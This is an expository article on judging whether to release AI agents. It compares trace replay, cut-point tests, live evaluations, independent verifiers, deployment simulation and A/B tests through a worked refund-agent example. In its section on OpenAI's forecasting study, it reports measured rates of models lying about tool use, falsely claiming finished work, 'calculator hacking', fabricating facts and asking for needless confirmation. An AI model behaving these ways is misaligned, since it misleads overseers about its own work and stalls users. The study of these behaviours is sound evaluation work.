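# Replay tests, live evaluations, independent verification and production monitoring as evidence for releasing AI agents

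## What a release decision needs to know, and which evidence can answer it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, search documents and answer customers, and they often change the model, the instructions or the tools. Each change produces a candidate version, which the team must release, hold for more testing or, if it already serves users, withdraw. The evidence for that decision comes from replays of recorded runs, fresh runs on test tasks, checks of the outcome by something other than the agent, records of the agent in service and sometimes experiments on users. These sources are evidence about different questions, and teams easily mistake a good result from one for an answer to another.

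The harness is the software around the model. It passes inputs to the model, carries out the model's tool calls, and applies rules such as a spending limit. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first input to final state. A run that forms part of a test is called a trial. A trace is the stored record of a run's model calls, tool calls, responses and results.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and harness together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks in two harnesses. It solved 63.5% of them in one harness and 34.9% in the other. Changing the harness therefore produces a new agent, even if the model stays the same.

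### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

Programmers typically test ordinary software by giving a function a fixed input and comparing the output with the expected one. A test that passes today should keep passing until someone changes the code. This is not true of agents, most obviously because their outputs vary from run to run.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs to measure that variation. They tested three models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is, and ran every task ten times in each combination. An agent's score on the whole task set varied between repetitions by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, so a three-point gain from a single run of a candidate may be noise. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not eliminate the variation,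 and one agent still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

Some of the variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists timeouts, retry policies and the external environment among the sources. Tools also read state that changes in normal use. An agent that looks up an order gets a different answer once the parcel arrives, so a test that passed on Monday can fail on Tuesday with no change to the code.

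Anyone deciding whether to release an agent also needs to know what its actions change. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends its conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the test should check whether the database holds a reservation. A refund agent moves money, and carelessly repeating a test could move it twice. Teams therefore test against a copy of the payment system, though they may not be sure how closely it resembles the original.

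An earlier test pass also becomes weaker evidence as the agent changes. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, that a change to a prompt, a model or an interface can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted.

### Two versions of a refund agent

Suppose a company has a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. Version A is in service, and candidate B has a newer model and a rewritten prompt. The company counts a ticket as resolved if the agent does not hand it off to a human and the customer does not make contact again within seven days. The company can't tell from a transcript alone that a ticket was resolved, because that also depends on what the customer does in the week after the conversation. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses a support agent with this outcome as a running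 example; the refunds, the two versions and all the numbers given for them here are invented for illustration.

Schultzberg also defines releasing a change as a mistake if its true effect on the outcome is zero or negative, and rejecting it as a mistake if the effect is positive. Both definitions depend on how B compares with A, so a percentage for B alone, however high, is not enough to decide whether to release it.

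Suppose the company tries B in a small pilot. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, divide the tasks of data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which includes causal claims. All three kinds of claim could come out of the pilot:

- "B resolved 62% of the 500 tickets it handled" is descriptive. Counting is enough to establish it.
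- "B will resolve about 62% of tickets next month" is predictive. It also requires next month's tickets to resemble the pilot's.
- "B resolves more tickets than A would on the same tickets" is causal. It requires some way of knowing what A would have done.

The counterfactual is the outcome that would have occurred if only the change under study had been different, which here means what A would have done with B's tickets. The treatment effect is the average difference in the outcome that the change causes. Each ticket goes to only one version, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same ticket.

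The three claims can differ greatly. Suppose the pilot's manager, as a sensible precaution, sent B mostly simple tickets and left most of the disputed refunds to A, and that the two groups of tickets were otherwise alike.

| Illustrative figures | Simple tickets resolved | Disputed refunds resolved | Simple tickets as share of total | All tickets resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on its pilot tickets | 68% | 38% | 80% | 62% |
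| A on the rest of the queue | 70% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| A on B's pilot tickets (unobservable) | 70% | 40% | 80% | 64% |
| B on next month's whole queue | 68% | 38% | 50% | 53% |

B's raw resolution rate is seven points higher than A's, but B is two points worse on both kinds of ticket. A would have resolved 64% of the tickets that B handled, compared with B's 62%. The 62% accurately describes the pilot, but it is nine points off as a forecast, and relying on it to choose between A and B would lead to the wrong choice.

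Statisticians call this problem confounding, meaning that something other than the change differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy. Women who smoke while pregnant also differ from those who do not in diet, drinking and access to care. These differences all affect infant mortality, so comparing death rates between the two groups mixes the effects of these differences with the effect of smoking.

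The usual remedy is to compare like with like, as the table does by splitting tickets into two kinds. This works only if the analyst knows what to split by. Adjusting for birthweight makes the smoking comparison worse, because smoking lowers birthweight. A support team would make the same error if it compared A and B only on conversations of under five messages, because the version of the agent affects how long a conversation runs. The analyst can't detect this mistake from any accuracy score computed from the records, and needs to know something about how tickets, agents and customers affect one another.

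Random assignment removes most of that burden. If a coin toss decides which version takes each ticket, A and B receive about the same mix of simple and disputed tickets. They are also about equally matched on factors nobody recorded, such as how angry the customer was before writing in. The difference between the two resolution rates then estimates the treatment effect, with a random error that tends to shrink as the number of tickets grows. In commercial web applications, this is called A/B testing.

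Prediction has a milder version of the same problem. *New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, and two models can differ significantly on the test questions without differing significantly across the population. Even generalized accuracy helps the refund team only if next month's tickets come from that population.

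### What each kind of evidence holds fixed

A team can work out what a piece of evidence supports by asking what stayed the same and what could change while they collected it.

| Evidence | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay of a trace | Every model and tool response, as recorded | Only the harness code that handles them | Does the harness still handle this recorded run as it did? |
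| Cut-point replay | The recorded responses at all other steps | Chosen steps, which new code executes | What does the new code do at this point in a known run? |
| Deployment simulation | The openings of real past conversations | The candidate model's next response | How often would the candidate respond in a given way to situations like these? |
| Live task evaluation | The tasks, the starting state and the scoring | The agent's whole path, with model and tools responding | How often does the agent succeed at these tasks? |
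| Independent verification | A finished run and the criteria for success | The verdict, whatever the agent claimed | Did this run achieve what it should have? |
| Production observation | The choice of version, though not who meets it or when | Users, tickets, tool state, season | What happened, and how often, while this version served users? |
| A/B test | The mix of cases, alike on average for both versions | The version | What difference does B make compared with A? |

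Deployment simulation is the clearest example of a predictive claim. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it at OpenAI to estimate how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the estimates with the rates measured after release. This comparison tests a forecast, but it does not test a causal claim. If the refund team forecasts a 53% resolution rate for B and B achieves it, the team still does not know what rate A would have achieved that month.

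The table lists independent verification as a separate type of evidence, and it can serve as one for a single refund, where the payment record can settle whether the money reached the right customer. But verification is also part of the other methods. A live task evaluation needs a verifier (a program, a model or a person) to decide which runs count as successes. Anthropic sketches one for a refund task, which checks that the ticket's status is resolved, that the refund has gone through and that the amount is no more than $100. Williams and colleagues used a language model to label misbehaviour. An A/B test has to classify tickets as resolved or unresolved, and even a replay needs a rule for deciding whether two outputs match. An error in the verifier therefore affects every figure that depends on it, and random assignment does not correct the bias if the verifier is more lenient towards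 B's style of writing than towards A's.

The methods that come closest to answering the release question also tend to take the most time and resources. Automated tests can run on every change without affecting users, whereas Anthropic estimates that an A/B test takes days or weeks to reach a clear result, given enough traffic. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 of the 20 teams interviewed between April and November 2025 had no curated set of test tasks and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. In a wider survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation methods had people check the agent's outputs. That percentage is only a rough guide, because few people answered and many of them probably came from the researchers' own networks.

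Some teams had no quick verifier to base a test on. One team, whose agent handled insurance approvals, learned of errors through financial losses or delays for patients. In the research literature, however, Ge and colleagues found that controlled evaluations were common and evidence from sustained operation was much scarcer.

### How a pass on one question becomes a pass on another

Stefan Creadore, an independent researcher, built a harness called Praxa and wrote a study of it. Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, lists six questions that claims about agents tend to run together. In slightly plainer words, with the refund agent added, they are:

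1. Does the source code encode the intended rule, say that refunds above $100 need a person's approval?
2. Do deterministic tests exercise that rule?
3. Does the rule hold where the system actually runs, at the connection to the payment service?
4. Does a controlled experiment with a real model show a benefit on tasks?
5. Has anyone authorised an independently reviewed candidate to serve users?
6. Does observation in deployment show real benefit, or less harm?

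This is one author's account of his own system, and outsiders cannot reproduce much of it because the raw test reports and parts of the code are private. The distinction it makes is still useful here because it holds whether or not Praxa works well.

People can mistake evidence about one question for evidence about another without anyone lying. Suppose an engineer reports that every test of the approval rule passed. The product manager takes this to mean that B cannot overpay in the live payment system. By the release meeting, the presentation slide reads "validated", and a director concludes that customers will be better off, although nobody has any evidence about customers.

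Creadore is careful not to claim more than his own results support. All 1,027 of Praxa's unit tests passed, but he claims only that one revision of the code met its own declared rules. He does not count 61 checks on the structure of prompts as 61 evaluations of a model's responses. The deployed code and configuration included routes for learning from failed actions, but he had not observed any of them run to completion, so he claims no improvement from them. Evidence about one revision also does not carry over to another, so if someone adjusted B's prompt after the tests, the refund team could not use those results as evidence for the new version.

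Authorisation is the only one of the six that no measurement can supply. A high score may persuade the person who decides, but in Praxa no score can put a candidate into service by itself.

*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent could pass every benchmark and still be abandoned by its intended users. The paper gives no measured case, but the possibility is plausible because benchmark tasks don't test whether people will keep using an agent. Production monitoring would show the drop in use but not the reason for it.

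Creadore's question about deployment needs a further distinction between whether outcomes changed and whether the new agent caused the change. Service records can show that resolutions rose after B replaced A, but they would show the same rise if a courier strike had ended that week and the angry tickets had stopped coming. To show that B caused the rise, the team needs a defensible estimate of what A would have done with the same week's tickets.

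## Deterministic replay of recorded runs

A team can play a recorded run through both the old and new versions of its agent's code, which it cannot do with a live ticket. During playback, stored responses replace the model and the tools, which are the parts most likely to vary. If the two versions then behave differently, the code caused the difference. The comparison covers only that run and the parts of the agent that execute during playback.

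### Why a second run differs from the first

Suppose version A once paid a customer far too much. If we send A the same message again to investigate the error, it may well handle the message correctly. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this variation, as the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues showed.

At temperature zero a model always picks the word with the highest score, but the scores can shift. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and a change in the batch can change that order. If two words are almost tied, a small change in their scores can change which one the model picks, and the agent then continues from different text. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) attributes variation at temperature zero to rounding and changing batches.

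The amount of variation depends on the model and how it is run. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) took finished runs by programming agents, restored the files to an earlier step, and let the same model continue from there at temperature zero. About half of the continuations by a 14-billion-parameter model matched the original action for action. With a 4-billion-parameter model compressed into a different number format, 90% to 96% diverged. The model and the format changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

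Changed tool data and retries add to the variation, and even code an agent has already written can behave differently the second time. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, without calling a model. The printed output, database changes and test verdict all matched the originals in 42 runs. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, all three matched in 68 runs.

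Most of the extra mismatches came from printed text that varied with the expiry of login tokens. When only database changes and verdicts were compared, the gap between the two methods fell from 26 runs to four, with one run unresolved under both. A claim that a replay "reproduced" a run therefore means little unless the team states which differences it counts.

### Recording and playback

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a system of that name for recording agents and playing them back. Most tools of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

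1. The developer marks each boundary, meaning a point where a second run could go another way. Chronicle's boundaries are model calls, tool calls and routing choices, which determine the agent's next step. Code that reads a clock or draws a random number needs a boundary as well.
2. As the agent runs, the recorder saves the input and output at each boundary, along with details such as the model version and sampling settings. It strips out secrets before it writes anything. If a loop crosses the same boundary three times, the recorder saves three numbered records.
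3. During playback, the surrounding code executes normally. When it reaches a boundary it receives the stored output, and no call goes to the model or tool.
4. If the code makes a request that has no matching record, playback stops with an error.

Without the last step, playback could send an unmatched request to the live model, and a test could pass on a response that nobody had recorded. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report from October, describes an open-source recorder of the same name that also stops if the code leaves a recorded response unused, which catches changes that silently skip a step. Its permissive mode logs mismatches and continues, but it can send unsupported model calls to the real provider, so a pass in that mode is weaker evidence.

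Playback gives no protection at a boundary that the developer forgot to mark. If the refund tool had no marked boundary, playing back the run could send a second real payment.

Some tools record network traffic instead of relying on marking by hand. A proxy, a program between the agent and outside services, copies each request and response to a file. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) explains this approach for the company's own agent software, and Mudasiru's *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses it in a tool called agrepl. A proxy requires no changes to the agent's code, but it can't record a clock reading or random number that stays inside the agent's program.

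Mudasiru ran 250 replays across five workloads and reports a replay fidelity of 1.0, with the median step taking 98.3% less time. Taiwrash, in *agrepl*, the project's code repository, describes replay as a lookup and not a re-execution. The summary doesn't give the formula for fidelity, but a working lookup should get a perfect score on any sensible definition. The score is evidence that agrepl returned what it had stored, but it gives no reason to expect the same agent to do the same thing again with a live model.

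### Matching a request to its record

The playback software needs a rule for matching each new request to a stored response. The simplest rule is to return the responses in their original sequence, but Song points out that this breaks easily with agents. Suppose the agent looked up a customer's order and then the refund policy in the recorded run, but a live model with a new prompt looks up the policy first. The software returns the order details when the agent asks for the policy, and the test fails even though either sequence would have been acceptable.

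Chronicle counts the crossings of each boundary separately, so the third call to a tool receives that tool's third recorded response. Calls to two different tools can therefore swap order and still receive the right responses. But if two calls to the same tool swap, each receives the other's response, and Chronicle raises no error because the number of calls still matches the recording. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this gap and suggest also checking the order of calls.

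A stricter rule compares the content of requests. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. For a tool response, it computes the hash from the tool's name and arguments. Replay can then find the right response in any order, but if one word of the prompt changes, the model requests that contain it no longer match the recording. This helps a team notice accidental changes to the prompt, but a team that rewrote its prompt on purpose can't reuse the recorded responses to those requests.

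Song recommends parameter-matching test doubles, which are stand-ins for tools that choose a response from the arguments and the simulated state of the session. The state matters because the correct answer to a question like "Has order 4190 been refunded?" changes from no to yes once the refund is made. Song normalises the arguments before matching them, so that trivial differences in format don't prevent a match. The reasoning is sound, but Song offers worked examples and no controlled experiment, so readers can't tell how many false failures the method would avoid. If a live model is calling the doubles, the team is running a new trial, even though the tool responses came from an old run.

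### Different operations called replay

People use "replay" both for playing back stored responses and for running the agent again with a live model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September paper, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), tries to avoid the confusion by naming four modes:

- Forensic replay executes nothing. It shows the stored run to someone investigating it.
- Mocked replay runs the application's code again, with model responses from the record.
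- Exact replay runs everything again in the captured environment, including the model. The result is identical only if the original run was deterministic.
- Semantic replay runs everything again, possibly with a different model, and compares the meaning of the outputs.

In the September paper, mocked replay made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. That release took model responses from the record but still called the tools live. To limit harm from these calls, it classified tools by their side effects and replaced calls to the riskier ones with dry runs unless the operator allowed the live calls.

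By October, NovaFabric could also serve recorded results from some tools, though Seyedkazemi Ardebili had not repeated the experiment. "Exact" had come to mean a report on whether a run was eligible for exact reproduction, and "semantic" had come to mean scoring recorded responses by text similarity. Kim and Lee (2026) also count rescoring a stored trace as replay in *BTS-AgentBench*, though no agent runs. A statement that a candidate "passed replay" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes which parts executed.

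In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) uses "replay" to mean live reruns and measures how much of an agent's behaviour repeats. The study covers 2,957 runs on two sets of 50 invented cases, one involving suspicious transactions and the other faulty data records. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same recorded decision in every repetition on 84% of the data cases it attempted, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On the transaction cases, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its order of tools more often than its decision (92% of cases against 86%), and in three cases the tools stayed the same while the decision changed.

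In one data case, a trade had a negative price. Sonnet's recorded decision was "quarantine" in all three runs, but only one called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. A test comparing only decisions would have treated the runs as identical. Even the agreement on "quarantine" is uncertain evidence, because the software recorded that label by default whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, and the logs don't show when this happened.

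The number of repetitions also affects these percentages. If each run has a 90% chance of one label and a 10% chance of another, three independent runs all agree 73% of the time, and eight all agree only about 43% of the time. Khatchadourian ran local models eight times per case and hosted models three times, so the two groups' figures are not directly comparable. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites the study for the claim that repeatability and accuracy are not detectably correlated, but the current version leaves out a pooled correlation that appeared in earlier versions and no longer supports that claim.

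Some records were also incomplete. In cases where decisions changed, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs, so an investigator could not see what the tools had returned. In a follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian treats the accuracy of the record as a separate thing to measure.

### A refund limit under full and cut-point replay

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 4190, which cost $41.90. Version A's model enters the order number as the amount, and the refund tool pays out $4,190. The figures are illustrative, but Chronicle's test cases include a refund with the same kind of mistake. The team changes the refund tool's code so that it rejects any amount above $100. It then writes a test for the recorded run, and the test passes only if no refund above $100 goes through.

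In full replay, the model's request and the tool's reply both come from the record. The refund tool's code never runs, so changing it can't affect the result. The test fails because the recorded reply confirms a payment of $4,190.

In cut-point replay, the team again takes the model's request from the record, but runs the refund tool's new code against a copy of the payment system. The tool refuses the $4,190 request, so the test passes.

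| Illustrative test: no refund above $100 goes through | Old code | New limit of $100 | Limit mistyped as $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cut-point replay with the refund tool live | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Full replay is still useful for checking code between the boundaries. If the team rewrote the code that reads the model's request, full replay would run it on a real recorded request and expose any change in the result. It would also run a limit placed between the boundaries instead of inside the tool. The limit would block the call before it reached the refund tool, leaving the recorded payment unused, and a strict replay would report the mismatch.

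The cut-point result is causal evidence about the limit, because the team can run the old and new tools on the same request, with everything before it held fixed, and compare the outcomes. But it only shows the effect on that one request. It doesn't show how often the model requests too large a refund, or how many legitimate refunds above $100 the new tool will reject. Neither kind of replay tests B's new model, because both supply A's recorded request whichever model B uses.

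### How well cut-point tests caught faults

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded incidents. Five were the refund, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email sent to too wide an audience, a payment to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In the sixth, a trading tool read a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when asked to sell about $1,000. Each agent made a model call, a tool call and then another model call. The tests used simulated models with fixed responses instead of real ones.

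For every incident, the cut-point test failed the faulty tool, passed a corrected version and passed a harmless edit. The tests also tolerated 30 unrelated wording changes. By comparison, full stubbing, in which every response comes from the record, failed all three versions each time. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together, so they treat the six-out-of-six result as a check that the mechanism works and make no claim about how many faults it would detect elsewhere.

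They also ran a more demanding check, a mutation study. A program introduced small errors into the corrected tools, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and produced 192 faulty versions called mutants. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the correct code. Cut-point tests killed 51 mutants, and full stubbing killed none.

Of the 141 survivors, 31 changed only details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. The other 110 behaved correctly on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have killed them. Excluding those 110, the cut-point tests killed 51 of 82, or 62%. No survivor let the recorded unsafe action through.

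The 110 are the more serious problem for the refund team. If someone mistyped the limit as $1,000, the tool would still reject $4,190 and the test would pass, but the tool would also pay a mistaken refund of $900. To catch that error, the team needs a test with an amount between $100 and $1,000, which this incident does not provide.

Chawla and Koul also ran full replay on the suite 20 times, with no divergences and no model calls. This shows that playback is stable, but not that it would faithfully reproduce a run with a real provider, because the simulated models would have given the same responses anyway. The incidents included no loops or retries, and Chronicle cannot yet record parallel tool calls.

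Speed is a clearer advantage. Running all six cut-point tests once took 3.6 milliseconds, so a team could run them on every code change. Recording added about 23 microseconds per boundary crossing. In 50 calls to a real model with recording on and 50 with it off, the difference in average time was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### When the record no longer applies

Once the new refund tool refuses the payment, the next recorded response is out of date. In the original run, the payment succeeded and the model told the customer that the money was on its way. Replaying that message after a refusal would make no sense. Song writes that recorded observations become invalid once a candidate takes an unrecorded path.

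Chronicle's tests deal with this by executing the final model step as well as the tool. This is free and repeatable with a simulated model. A real model would cost money and its closing message could vary, but a test that checks only the refund would still produce the same result.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a similar method for debugging systems of several agents. The method replays recorded results up to a chosen step, checking that each request matches the recorded one, then makes a change and runs everything live from there. Because the live part is a new run, it might have turned out differently even without the change. To tell a successful repair from a lucky second attempt, the team needs control runs that restart from the same step without the change.

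Gonuguntla used such controls to measure how quickly a recording loses its value when another model takes over. The experiment ran two small models on real programming tasks and restarted runs at 30% and 70% of their length, continuing from each point once with the original model and once with the other.

After an early switch, about three-quarters of the continuations took a different action at the first step, compared with 35% of the controls for one original model and 6% for the other. Only the recorded steps before the first difference still applied. They made up 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps after an early switch and 34% to 39% after a late one.

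Gonuguntla then tried to predict the result of each switch from the second model's own stored run on the same task. The predictions matched the real outcomes 97% to 100% of the time, but nearly every run failed, so a high match rate was easy to reach. In five cases either the prediction or the real outcome was a success, and all five predictions were wrong. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the original models solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the evidence that paths diverge is much stronger than the evidence about final outcomes.

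A restart can also go wrong when everything visible matches. Liu and Lu reconstructed one run in two ways that gave the same printed output, database contents and test verdict. But one reconstruction had issued 20 different login tokens, while the other had issued the same token each time. They then ran a program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. This worked when the tokens were different, but when they were the same, the program had logged out the token it was trying to use and was locked out. A refund agent restarted halfway through a ticket could have the same trouble with login sessions or pending payments, even if the conversation and order records were correct.

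Song suggests replacing fixed recordings with a simulator when an agent's actions change what later tools should return. A simulator can respond to paths nobody recorded, but it may miss the same problems as the software that scores the run, so Song also recommends confirming improvements in a limited live release.

### Turning incidents into regression tests

A regression test checks that a change has not brought back an old fault. Song proposes writing one for every production failure the team captures. Domain experts remove sensitive data and write a case that reproduces the failure. Once the team merges a fix, the case permanently joins the set that later releases must pass. The team can retire a case through a formal review if the rules change, but nobody may drop it just because the new version fails it.

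Chawla and Koul recommend storing the trace and its test alongside the code. If a later version crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than before, playback stops and the team knows it needs a new recording. Someone still has to check whether the extra or missing step is a fault or an intended change.

Such a suite is good evidence that known faults have not returned in the code it executes, but poor evidence about new faults. A case enters the suite only if something went wrong and somebody noticed, and people notice a $4,190 refund more readily than a $12 overpayment. If B passes all 40 of the team's recorded incidents (another illustrative figure), the 100% pass rate does not estimate its success on next month's tickets, because the incidents are not a representative sample of those tickets.

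Adding incidents helps, but each recording still covers one path through the agent. The more B differs from A, the fewer of those paths B is likely to follow. B's new model might never confuse an order number with an amount, but start refunding customers who only asked where their parcel was. No recording of A contains that mistake, so the team can find it only by letting B generate its own responses.

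## Replaying real conversations with a new model

In deployment simulation, B writes its own replies to conversations that A has had with real customers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presented the method in June. Williams and colleagues report the full study, including the forecasts that failed.

### From old conversations to a checked forecast

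The method has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each message it keeps the prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including that message, and discards everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix, in a setting as close to production as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the team was not already tracking.
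4. The team adds anything important to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and measures how often it occurs in the simulated responses. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the team applies the same grading to real traffic. It checks whether the audit missed anything, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close the forecast came.

The user never answers the new response, so the method simulates only one turn. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

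The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out Enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with a file attached, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. A GPT-5 model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to falsely claiming to have finished work.

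Researchers who already know the real rates can adjust a simulation until it matches them. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

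### How well the forecasts did

The study compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will be the same as under the previous model. The other, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that have led models to misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts when it releases a model.

The researchers could compare how well the simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted whether rates would rise or fall for nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, giving 27 comparisons. In the 13 where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and Challenging Prompts seven times. In the other 14, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. The simulation's advantage therefore came entirely from the large changes, and nobody knows before a release which changes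 will be large. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts on the large changes were ties, because neither the old nor the new model produced any extremist content on those prompts.

The team also forecast exact rates. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

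The preregistered test used a stricter score. If a behaviour appears in *K* of *N* responses and the forecast rate was *p*, the loss is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower is better. The simulation had a lower loss than the forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was not lower (p-value 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

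Some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very good and others were badly wrong:

| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
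| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which a team that assumed no change would have missed. But the simulation did worse than that assumption on fabricated facts, cancelling the gain, and calculator hacking accounts for most of why it was less accurate overall. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

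The comparison with Challenging Prompts on exact rates is also less certain than a p-value of 0.047 would normally mean. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. With the mistake corrected, the simulation led in six of nine categories instead of eight, and the researchers no longer call the result confirmatory. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either simpler method.

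The audit for new misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, they found that the audit would have caught it before release. Because calculator hacking was fairly common, this is weak evidence that the audit would catch subtler misbehaviour. At the scale of these experiments, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

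### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 twice, once on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic and once on prefixes from GPT-5.4's own traffic.

When GPT-5.4 answers its own prefixes, the conversations match those in production, so any gap between the simulated and real rates comes from the environment and is called the environment error. The model and environment are the same for both sets of prefixes, so the gap between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on the two sets is the prefix error.

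The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. The fix is encouraging, but a new set of blind forecasts would be better evidence that it works. The two errors can also partly cancel each other, so removing one may make some forecasts worse.

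A team can run a version of this check before releasing anything. In the refund example, the team would have A continue from prefixes of its own old conversations, then compare the resulting rates with A's known rates in service. If the rates disagree, the team should repair the simulation before using it to forecast B. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since B may rely on a badly simulated tool that A rarely used.

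The prefix error was smaller, but it could grow if a new version attracted different users or gained new tools. Misbehaviour rates also vary from week to week under the same model. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers suggest using the most recent traffic. OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 and warned in the model's system card that both the traffic and OpenAI's internal processing drift over time.

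### What a fixed conversation can establish

Unlike a live ticket, a simulated conversation can go to both versions. Suppose the refund team draws 10,000 conversation prefixes and has A and B each write the next reply to every one, in the same simulated environment. A promises a refund that the policy forbids in 40 replies, and B does so in 90 (illustrative figures). Because the conversations and the environment are identical, the switch from A to B caused the 50 additional forbidden promises, apart from random variation and grading errors.

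The comparison is fair only if A also generates new responses in the replay. Comparing B's simulated rate with A's rate in service would mix the effect of the new version with the effect of the simulation. Williams and colleagues avoid this when they forecast whether a rate will rise or fall, because they compare simulated rates for both models.

The claim that B will make 90 such promises per 10,000 replies next month is a forecast, so it also depends on a realistic environment and on next month's conversations resembling the sample. B's own behaviour can change those conversations. A customer may be complaining for the third time about a lost parcel because A handled the first two messages badly. B might have prevented the third complaint, or caused a different kind of complaint that does not appear in A's records.

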